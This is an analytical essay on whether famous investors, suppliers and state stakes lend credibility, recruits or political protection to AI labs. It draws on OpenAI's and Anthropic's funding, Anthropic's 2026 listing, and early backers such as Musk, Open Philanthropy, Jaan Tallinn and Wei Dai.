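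In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank's share was $30 billion. By March, commitments to the round had grown to $122 billion, which brought the valuation to $852 billion, up from $300 billion a year earlier.

OpenAI did not depend on Nvidia's original $100 billion. Within months of that plan stalling, it had commitments for a larger sum from a wider group. This supports the replaceability argument on money, at least for the most famous lab in a year when investors were eager.

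The sequence is weaker evidence of the value of Nvidia's endorsement, because Nvidia never pulled out. Other investors saw it reduce its commitment and then join the new round, which may have reassured them that it still believed in the company. The September announcement could also have persuaded suppliers and lenders to start negotiating before the plan stalled. A public refusal by Nvidia to invest at all would have been more informative, but researchers would still have had to separate the effect of losing its endorsement from the effect of worries about OpenAI's supply of chips.

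It also does not follow that the three investors were interchangeable. Without SoftBank, OpenAI would still have had $92 billion in commitments if the others had kept theirs, but whether they would have depends on terms that the companies have not published. A large investor may agree to join only if others do, in which case each investor's commitment helps secure the others even though none is indispensable.

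### When the investor is also the supplier

Amazon and Nvidia both sell computing to the labs they invest in. Critics call this circular financing because some of the investment returns to the investor as sales.

Anthropic's relationship with Broadcom provides an example. In November 2026, Broadcom bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. It also leases computing equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years. One dollar could travel as follows:

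1. Broadcom pays Anthropic $1 for newly issued shares.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar back to Broadcom as rent.
3. Broadcom records $1 of revenue. If the equipment costs it 50 cents to provide, it makes a profit of 50 cents.

Broadcom ends up with $1 of shares at a net cost of 50 cents, and Anthropic gets to use $1 of computing. (The 50 cents is illustrative, not Broadcom's actual margin.) Both companies' accounts show a dollar of business, but no outside investor or customer has contributed anything.

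This makes the purchase a weaker signal. Suppose the $1 of shares will be worth $2 if Anthropic succeeds and nothing if it fails. An ordinary investor should buy only if it thinks success is at least 50% likely. A supplier that expects the dollar to come back as sales, with 50 cents of profit, breaks even at 25%, so outsiders can infer from its purchase only that it puts the chance of success at 25% or higher.

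The calculation assumes that the investment causes extra orders. If Anthropic would have rented the equipment anyway, Broadcom has spent a full dollar on each dollar of shares. Anthropic's lease came before the share purchase, so Broadcom did not win that contract by investing, though the investment might help it win the next one. The lease is so much larger than the investment that a 1% profit on it would more than cover the loss if the shares became worthless.

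Several other buyers in the November sale also had large contracts with Anthropic. The table is based mainly on Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public.

| Buyer | Shares bought | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Supplies cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Supplies chips |
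| AMD | $2.5 billion | Supplies chips under a July 2026 agreement |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leases equipment for about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Due at least $47.2 billion by June 2033 |
| Micron | $1 billion | Makes memory used in AI chips |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufactures AI chips |

Suppliers have a great deal to lose if Anthropic fails. Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay its rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest on these loans builds up instead of being paid in cash. A company that waits years for payment must think the customer will survive. Broadcom's willingness to lend is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's solvency than its $1 billion of shares. It still isn't evidence that the shares are worth $83, because a lender only needs the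 borrower to be able to repay.

Outsiders can learn more from a supplier's investment when it comes with conditions. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic receives money tied to a target, outsiders learn that it met the target, which is more than they would learn from Google's name.

Labs with circular financing can also still have real customers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that about 44% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year came from sales through cloud providers' marketplaces. The buyers were the providers' customers, not the providers themselves.

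Grogan wrote in March 2026 that the circular structure behind the labs' valuations was collapsing. Anthropic's valuation has more than doubled since then. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, see a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, and think the valuations of private labs may reflect circular financing. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts the probability of a crash at 25%, partly because circular financing makes the industry fragile.

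A crash would hit the suppliers and the labs together. This shared exposure also makes the suppliers' endorsements less informative, because seven companies that all profit from AI spending don't judge independently whether it will continue.

Suppliers can offer access to scarce equipment, which other investors can't. When the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix joined the Series H, Anthropic said these relationships would help it expand its computing reliably. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for standard memory had risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic had good reason to want these companies as shareholders even if their names carried no prestige. A supplier may therefore be hard to replace as an investor for reasons other than its money or name.

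### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's listing comes closest to a public test of anchor investors at a frontier lab. On 10 November 2026, the company announced its price range and named the seven buyers in its $26 billion placement. Eight days later, it set the price at $83, above the $70–78 range, and increased the public offering from 825 million to 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026).

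The public offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks managing it used their option to buy another 147 million shares. The placement brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to the Anthropic (2026) closing announcement.

The price above the range is consistent with the seven named investors having reassured others. But the range and the names came out on the same day, so there is no range from before the announcement to compare. The banks may also have set a cautious range because the expected valuation had fallen sharply during the autumn, and then found more demand than they expected.

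Investors also already knew about most of the placement. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards investments they had already promised. A year earlier, Nvidia had disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors infer that Nvidia's purchase fulfilled that agreement. If so, only $3.5 billion of the $26 billion was new. Investors who had followed the company could learn little from seeing Google, AMD and Nvidia named again.

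The terms also weakened the endorsement. Each of the seven committed to spend a fixed sum at whatever price the offering set, so none of them vouched for the $83 price. They accepted shares without ordinary voting rights. Unlike most cornerstone investors in Hong Kong, they did not promise to keep their shares for a fixed period, although American securities law restricts how soon they can resell them to the public.

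Anthropic could have completed its public offering without the placement, although the placement depended on the offering. The seven companies bought only 2.4% of Anthropic. Demand for the public offering was heavy, so other investors would probably have bought many of those shares, though perhaps not at $83.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

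Certification theory predicts a small first-day gain, but Anthropic would have raised nearly $16 billion more if it had sold its shares at the first day's closing price. By the measure that Megginson and Weiss used for venture capitalists, seven famous anchor investors did not prevent a substantial discount.

The discount then disappeared as the shares fell from a close of $88.91 on 20 November to $81.91 on 24 November, below the $83 offer price, after trading as low as $75.61 that day (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). One analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 4 December, the shares rose 11% to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).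 Whether the offer price seems too low or too high depends on which day's share price it is compared with.

Press reports of the company's total value vary even more than the share price. At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.10 trillion counting only the shares that existed after the offering and placement, and $1.51 trillion by the widest count. Comparing one newspaper's figure for November with another's for December could therefore suggest a large rise or fall that never happened.

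### Endorsement and criticism in the same week

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price, the Center for AI Safety published the statement calling the company unsafe. If a respected investor's endorsement can help a lab, criticism from respected people should also be able to hurt it.

The first two days suggest that investors took little notice of the statement. Anthropic priced its shares above the range that evening, and they rose the next day while the market fell. Most buyers had probably placed their orders before they could read the statement, but those who bought at $111.50 the next morning could have read it first.

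Investors may have learned nothing new about profits from the statement. Anthropic's own prospectus warns of existential risks to humanity, so anyone who bought the shares could already have read a similar warning. The statement was also mainly an attack on Anthropic's moral legitimacy, not its earning power.

Six days later, the shares were below the offer price. Shares across the AI industry had already been under pressure for weeks, and Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes the listing as a widely watched proxy for the whole sector. The timing alone can't separate the effect of the critics' statement from that of investors' worries about spending, competition or interest rates.

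On 20 November, CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported that GIC, the Singaporean fund, would keep its investment. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% that day. It would be implausible to blame GIC's support for the fall, and it is no more reasonable to credit the seven anchors with the price rise that followed their announcement.

In theory, GIC's decision not to sell should count for more than the placement. GIC had no chips to sell, it had led a round nine months earlier, and it was giving up a chance to take a large profit. Yet a fund that owns many shares has a reason to say publicly that it isn't selling, because an expected sale would push down the price of the shares it still holds. The statement will be most credible if GIC still hasn't sold years from now, but by then other investors will have plenty of better evidence about Anthropic.

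To show that the anchors or the critics changed the price, a researcher would need a similar lab that listed in the same market without them. OpenAI has not listed, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a poor match because it earns much of its money from rockets and satellites. Even a good comparison would measure only the effect on people who buy shares. Share prices in the first weeks of trading would not show whether an engineer turned down a job at Anthropic because of the statement, or whether a legislator took the statement more seriously because of who signed it.

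## What early investors and labs have said

Some of the people involved in funding AI labs have explained in emails, in court and on internet forums why a lab wanted a particular backer, which market data can't show. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic when they were new. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with Elon Musk as its most famous donor, and Anthropic's first investors in 2021 included people known for worrying about AI.

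### Musk's name and OpenAI's first recruits

In June 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was trying to interest Musk in a new AI lab. He hoped Musk would come by about once a month to talk to the researchers. Even if Musk had no time for that, Altman wrote, being "publicly supportive" would probably be "really helpful for recruiting". The email appears in Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages mostly made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

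Altman wanted Musk's public support even if Musk gave none of his time, and few founders have said so as plainly. He said it nine years before the lawsuit gave either man a reason to exaggerate or play down the value of that support.

Altman also proposed that Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz should help govern the lab, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of the trial exhibits. He might have found another famous name to replace Musk's, but in October, two months before the launch, he told Musk that Gates had not yet committed and that Mark Zuckerberg would probably decline, since Facebook had its own AI lab.

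In November, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement that he hoped would appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk preferred a version that would win over the general public, with a longer one for recruits. He was therefore thinking about moral legitimacy as well as hiring.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In the same email, Musk said he wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

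Musk gave far less than that. OpenAI (2024) says he donated less than $45 million and everyone else donated more than $90 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said in court he gave $38 million, although he had written in 2023 that it was $100 million. Covering the rest of the billion would have required about $910 million from him, and $38 million is roughly 4% of that. The pledge was for money to be given eventually, not all in the first few years, and Musk testified that he had begun to lose trust in OpenAI's leaders around 2017.

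If the announcement attracted recruits, they were responding mostly to promised money that never came. An anonymous donor who gave the same $38 million could not have had that effect, so it should be credited to Musk's name rather than his money. Musk was one of the few people who could make a promise of that size believable, but a name that attracts people through an unkept promise also misleads them.

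Musk told Altman in the emails that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and they acknowledged in their drafts that the pay would be low compared with other offers. In early 2016, the lab was offering new researchers $175,000 a year plus a bonus of about $125,000. Brockman told Musk that one candidate, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, was very close to accepting. At that rate, accepting would have meant giving up about $500,000 a year, so something besides pay must have appealed to the candidate.

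Musk may not have been what drew OpenAI's founding researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote that they were all motivated by the mission. He quoted them as saying that DeepMind, which was preparing large counteroffers, did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Some may have come to work with Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher who had agreed to join from Google. Pay also mattered. A candidate from Facebook worried about taking a pay cut, and the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch.

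Besides lending his name, Musk helped OpenAI with recruiting and hardware. He offered to telephone any recruit who hesitated, and he testified that he had recruited Sutskever himself, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. Because this help also made Musk useful, testimony about his overall importance overstates the value of his name alone.

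When OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk about the missing money, he replied that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. "Without me, it would not exist," he said. He was seeking up to $134 billion in damages, so he had good reason to rate these contributions highly. Altman told Musk in a text message, published by Internal Tech Emails, that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him. Altman's statement is more persuasive because it went against his company's interests, but he was asking Musk to stop attacking OpenAI in public, which gave him a reason to be generous with credit. Neither man could know what would have happened if Musk had refused in 2015.

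Within a year of the launch, OpenAI's own name had become valuable to others. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing, at list prices, for $10 million. Under the draft terms, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's software and the two would promote Microsoft's cloud service together. The $50 million discount was larger than all the cash Musk gave, though it probably cost Microsoft much less, since list prices are well above costs. Besides the promotion, Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technical feedback.

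### After Musk withdrew

Musk's departure is a rough test of how much his name mattered to OpenAI. In August 2017, during an argument over control of OpenAI, the manager of Musk's money withheld the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to continue withholding it. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and other running costs.

The following January, Musk warned his co-founders that if OpenAI didn't improve, he would "publicly reduce my association" with it, a threat that would matter only if the association was valuable to the lab. He added that he would not let people believe he had more influence on the lab, or spent more time on it, than he did. Altman's 2015 proposal had risked giving that impression, because a recruit who saw Musk's name on the announcement could reasonably have assumed that he was monitoring the lab.

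Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Altman testified that people then asked what this would mean for OpenAI's funding and whether Musk would take revenge (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). He also said the departure raised morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)). If both statements are true, Musk's name helped OpenAI attract donors even though some of its staff disliked working with him.

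OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. If Musk had kept giving $5 million a quarter, OpenAI would still have been about $30 million short, so the loss of his money explains less than half of the gap. The loss of his endorsement might explain some of the rest, but OpenAI still had well-known donors that year, including Amazon's cloud business and foundations belonging to Hoffman and Moskovitz.

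A simpler explanation is that few donors will give such sums to a lab that can never pay them back. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The chance of a return seems to have helped OpenAI raise money more than any donor's reputation did, although its language models had also improved by then.

Much of this rests on Altman's word. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility by citing testimony from several former OpenAI figures (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). According to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), the judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. The emails deserve more weight than either man's memories, but lawyers on each side chose which ones to show the jury. The emails are also better evidence of what the founders expected from Musk's name than of what it achieved.

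### Open Philanthropy's grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz's fortune, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy stressed the benefits of a partnership with OpenAI over the value of the money.

Open Philanthropy wanted its grant to give it influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. That influence works through a board seat and would exist even if nobody outside knew about the grant, so it is not an effect of Open Philanthropy's name. But outsiders did know about the grant, and Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs who has supported the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that it made OpenAI look legitimate to safety researchers who had been sceptical of the lab.

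Ellen doesn't quote any researcher who changed their mind, so this remains a guess, though a reasonable one. Open Philanthropy was known for its concern about AI risk, and a board member can inspect a lab's safety practices much better than most investors can. Its endorsement was therefore far more relevant on safety than Musk's or Microsoft's.

However, Karnofsky had personal ties to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. He shared a house with Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and with Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. A researcher who knew about these ties might have discounted the endorsement, or might have trusted it more because Karnofsky knew the people well.

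Ellen also says that the grant kept OpenAI afloat after Musk left. If a third of the grant arrived in 2018, that third was about a fifth of what OpenAI raised that year. OpenAI missed its target by half, so it would have struggled to find another $10 million. The replaceability argument is therefore weak for this grant, even as a claim about money.

One trial exhibit suggests that a conscientious backer's support can come with conditions. In September 2017, when the founders were considering a for-profit company, Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the idea and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Musk heard this at third hand, so it is weak evidence of what Karnofsky offered. Musk was also worried about appearances. According to notes of a call that month, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out*, he said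 it was vital to "not lose moral high ground" during the change.

### Anthropic's invitation to Wei Dai

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They invited the computer scientist Wei Dai, among others, to invest in the first round at a valuation of $1 billion. He declined because he did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He gave these reasons in the forum discussion of a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025).

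Anthropic had invited a number of people from two overlapping communities that worry about AI: rationalists, who are interested in clear reasoning, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Wei Dai also thought it did this "apparently to gain such implicit endorsements".

Wei Dai's "apparently" matters because he was inferring a motive. He had considered whether Anthropic wanted oversight from people who cared about safety. But investors like him would have put their money into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's stakes, and its manager would have held all their votes. Anthropic explained that this was common among start-ups. Wei Dai accepts this but points out that Anthropic could have let the investors vote through the vehicle.

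The lack of votes is good evidence that Anthropic was not looking for supervision, but much weaker evidence that it was looking for endorsements, because founders have other reasons to approach people they know. Friends can decide quickly and may be less likely than a venture capital firm to demand early profits. An email like the one Altman sent Musk would settle whether Anthropic wanted endorsements.

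Wei Dai first mentioned the refusal publicly in 2023, about two years later. Another forum member asked for earlier proof that the reason was risk rather than doubt about the returns. Wei Dai replied that he had formed his opinion of Dario Amodei's safety views from a private document and had thought it bad manners to discuss them openly.

That silence limited what the refusal could achieve. An engineer thinking of joining Anthropic in 2021 could find out that Jaan Tallinn had invested, but not that Wei Dai had declined. The same problem applied to the venture capitalists who quietly turned down Google. Giving up such a profitable investment would be a convincing sign of disapproval, but only to people who hear about it. Wei Dai says he doesn't regret declining, because he finds it hard to identify people or projects he could fund without fearing that they would do more harm than good.

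### Tallinn's reply

Tallinn, who led the $124 million round, had known Dario Amodei for years. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. So the most important investor seems to have made the approach himself, rather than being sought out by a company that wanted respectable names.

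Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". He had liked Anthropic's focus on safety but feared that one more lab would speed up the race. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher who he felt represented his worries, instead of joining the board himself. By the time of the interview, he had decided that "Plan A failed". He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than other labs, but neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research.

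The plan assumed that a lab would behave differently depending on who invested in it, since otherwise there would be no point in replacing careless investors with caring ones. Tallinn could still consistently hold that a caring owner changes decisions inside the lab while the owner's name changes nothing outside it. But anyone who defends an investment by saying both that the money was replaceable and that a better investor now holds the shares needs to explain why an investor's identity matters only when its effect is good.

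In 2025, Tallinn defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, in comments on an essay in which Ellen criticised Anthropic. He gave three reasons:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and without him Anthropic would probably have had venture capital from the start.
- He can give away more when his investments do well.
- His philanthropy is more needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when those investments pay off.

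He conceded that Wei Dai's refusal exposed a weakness in the first reason. If every safety-minded investor follows the same policy, each should consider the effect of all of them investing. Wei Dai answered that his reasons were different. He had mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of, or getting personally involved in, something that increased the risk. He had also feared that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour.

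Tallinn agreed that the signal was a real concern and said it "definitely gave me a pause" at the time. He had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of the race to build advanced AI. But when he imagined a world where he had declined, it didn't seem obviously better to him.

Ellen pressed Tallinn on this, arguing that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without him and Moskovitz, who also invested in the first round. If the wider safety community had also withheld its support, she said, Anthropic could have lost much of its base. Tallinn was certain that the founders could have raised as much money anyway, perhaps at a better valuation. He was less sure about recruiting, writing that it was plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped early on, "but that's unclear to me".

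Ellen then accepted that venture capitalists could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars even in 2021. That seems likely, because Anthropic's founders included leaders of the team behind GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day. There is some reason for doubt, because the journalist Karen Hao, whose book on OpenAI Ellen draws on, concluded that other companies and investors held back from the largest bets on scaling up AI until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. However, $124 million was not a bet of that size.

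Tallinn's remark about the valuation weakens his own argument. If the $1 billion included the new money, the investors got 12.4% of Anthropic. At a valuation 10% higher, they would have got 11.3%. If the founders turned down a better price, they gave up a larger share of their company to have Tallinn instead of a venture capital firm, like the founders in Hsu's survey who accepted lower offers from experienced investors. Tallinn thinks they simply did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his money was worth more to them than other people's, but not because of his reputation.

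An investor who fears AI has a motive to believe that his money made no difference. Tallinn's admission about recruiting therefore deserves more weight than his certainty about funding, although he admitted only that an effect was possible.

### Whether the backers attracted early staff

Wei Dai's account of his refusal also started an argument about whether one investor matters. One commenter told him he could have bought shares and said publicly that he didn't endorse the company. The commenter argued that Dai's stake would have been trivial compared with the rest of the funding, and that hardly any other investor would have taken it into account.

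A second commenter objected that early investors were much harder to replace than later ones. They claimed that most of Anthropic's early talent had joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse the company, and that a very large part of its valuation rested on that endorsement. The commenter also doubted that an investor could criticise a lab freely and still get into its next funding round.

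The two commenters could both be right, because the first was thinking mostly of other investors and the second mostly of recruits. That would match the AngelList experiments, in which job seekers responded to investors' names and experienced investors hardly did.

Even so, the second commenter gave no evidence about why people joined, and the claim about the valuation goes too far. By the time Anthropic listed, buyers were paying for its revenue, and its early recruits had many other reasons to stay. Anthropic also had endorsers who were not shareholders. Ellen points out that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, recommended the company to engineers. Its founders were also known for caring about safety, and had left OpenAI partly for that reason. Most of this support could have remained if Tallinn had not invested.

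One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote, in the discussion of Ellen's essay, that the company had seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. The comment doesn't mention investors, but this means little because the employee was answering criticism of Anthropic and had no particular reason to bring them up. The comment does show that a recruit could fully explain the decision to join by the company's purpose.

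The investors and the early staff also came from the same small community. They read the same arguments and often knew the founders personally. An engineer and an investor might both have trusted Anthropic because they trusted Dario Amodei, without either following the other. The presence of safety-minded backers alongside safety-minded recruits therefore doesn't show that the backers attracted the recruits. People who received offers from Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, including any who turned them down, would know best whether the founders mentioned the investors during recruitment and whether it made a difference.

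Anthropic later seemed less eager to be linked with these backers. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a critical forum post, accuses the company of playing down its ties to effective altruism and suggests it did so because the movement had acquired a bad reputation in some circles. The backers' reputation reassured engineers in San Francisco in 2021, but it may have been a handicap with other audiences a few years later.

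Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the extreme case. He was among effective altruism's most famous donors when FTX bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares, about a year after the company's first round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His disgrace did not cut Anthropic off from capital, since the company had a $300 million investment from Google by the spring of 2023, but Anthropic may still have lost some recruits or sold its shares for less.

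## Political cover: state investors and government shareholding

Recruits and investors can refuse to deal with a lab, but a government can stop it from releasing a model or ban its products from public contracts. A backer who made officials slower to use these powers could be very valuable to a lab. Such a backer would also matter for risk, because many of the labs' critics are relying on governments to slow the labs down.

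### Why officials might hold back

Some officials own shares themselves. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) found that members of the US Congress with more of their own money in financial companies were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank rescue. A lawmaker who owns shares in an AI lab has a similar reason to protect it, whoever the other shareholders are.

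When a public pension plan owns part of a lab, officials may also worry that a rule lowering the lab's value would cost future pensioners money. Before Anthropic's listing, Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American public plans stood to gain from it. These plans own so many different shares that one lab's troubles would barely affect them, but politicians might still fear the headlines.

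Investors can also provide access to officials, as when Amazon's chief executive met the defence secretary. A lab may also become a national champion, a company that officials support because they see it as representing the country against foreign rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could have that status because of their models, whoever owns the companies, so little of it comes from an investor's name.

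Apart from access, none of this requires anyone to admire the investor. A state fund with a terrible reputation can still protect a lab if officials don't want to offend the state behind it. So an investor may bring a lot of prestige and no political cover, or the reverse.

### Connected and state-owned companies

*Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) studied 450 companies in 35 countries that had close ties to a politician through a top officer or large shareholder. It compared each with a similar company in the same country that had no such tie. Between 1997 and 2002, governments bailed out 11.3% of the connected companies and 4.4% of the others.

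Among the companies that governments rescued, the connected ones were in worse financial shape, at the time and over the next two years. This suggests that governments applied a lower standard to them, though connected companies may also get into trouble more often, perhaps because they expect a rescue.

Rescuing a company is different from excusing it from a safety rule, and two studies of regulatory enforcement are closer to the latter. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that American companies with long-standing ties to politicians, through campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement by the financial regulator and paid lower penalties when they did. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities subject to the same environmental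 laws. The publicly owned ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalised.

The second result is the most worrying for anyone who wants governments to both own and regulate AI labs. But the public bodies in the study ran these facilities outright, and a regulator that fines a town's water utility takes money from the town's residents. A government that owned 5% of a lab would have much less reason to be lenient with it.

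State ownership also has disadvantages for a company. Borisova, Fotak and colleagues found in *Government ownership and the cost of debt* (2015) that companies with a government shareholder generally paid more to borrow, but paid less during the financial crisis. Lenders seem to expect the government to rescue the company in an emergency but interfere with it at other times. The weaker share-price gains after purchases by sovereign wealth funds also suggest that investors see drawbacks in state ownership.

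Political protection can also disappear with the politician who provides it. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) looked at Indonesian share prices during six episodes in the 1990s when rumours spread about President Suharto's health. Shares in companies close to Suharto fell more than other shares, and the gap was wider when the rumours were worse.

In China, state backing may also attract private investors. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a study of Chinese AI companies that had both government and private venture funding. The government had invested first in 71% of them, compared with the roughly half expected if the order were random. Private investors may be following the state's signal, or the state may just invest at an earlier stage.

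These studies are good evidence that ties to politicians, and sometimes state ownership, can protect a company, but not that a prestigious private investor can.

### The American proposals

OpenAI brought the idea of a public stake in American AI labs to the White House. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised it with President Trump in early 2025, according to Quartz (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* points out that the company did not specify where the fund's money would come from.

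Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, announced a much more radical plan on 2 June and introduced it as a bill on 18 June. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt the public. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it.

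Trump took up the idea the same week, but he had voluntary stakes in mind. He said he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted that stakes would give the government a financial incentive to help the companies grow, since even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion.

Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea.

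On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. No other lab had said it would join.

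A source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that day that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration. The company did support wider ownership in principle. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting government-backed savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies, and says that sovereign wealth funds might be needed if AI causes unprecedented unemployment.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any of these plans had produced a government stake in a frontier lab. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Sanders's bill was still in committee in August. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even a voluntary deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government got its 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants Congress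 had already approved, and the labs have no such grants to convert.

### Sharing the gains or buying protection

Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI with the public. If AI does much of the work people are now paid to do, more of the economy's income will go to the owners of AI companies and less to workers. People who own no shares would lose out, but a public fund would make them owners too.

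OpenAI's offer would redistribute a modest amount of money. Divided among 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion comes to about $125 each. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he didn't expect the labs to pay normal dividends for a very long time, so households might have to wait years for any cash.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, objects that a fund may shield AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that owns shares wants the companies to succeed, so a lab may be giving up 5% in exchange for that protection. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), calls the offer of a stake a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

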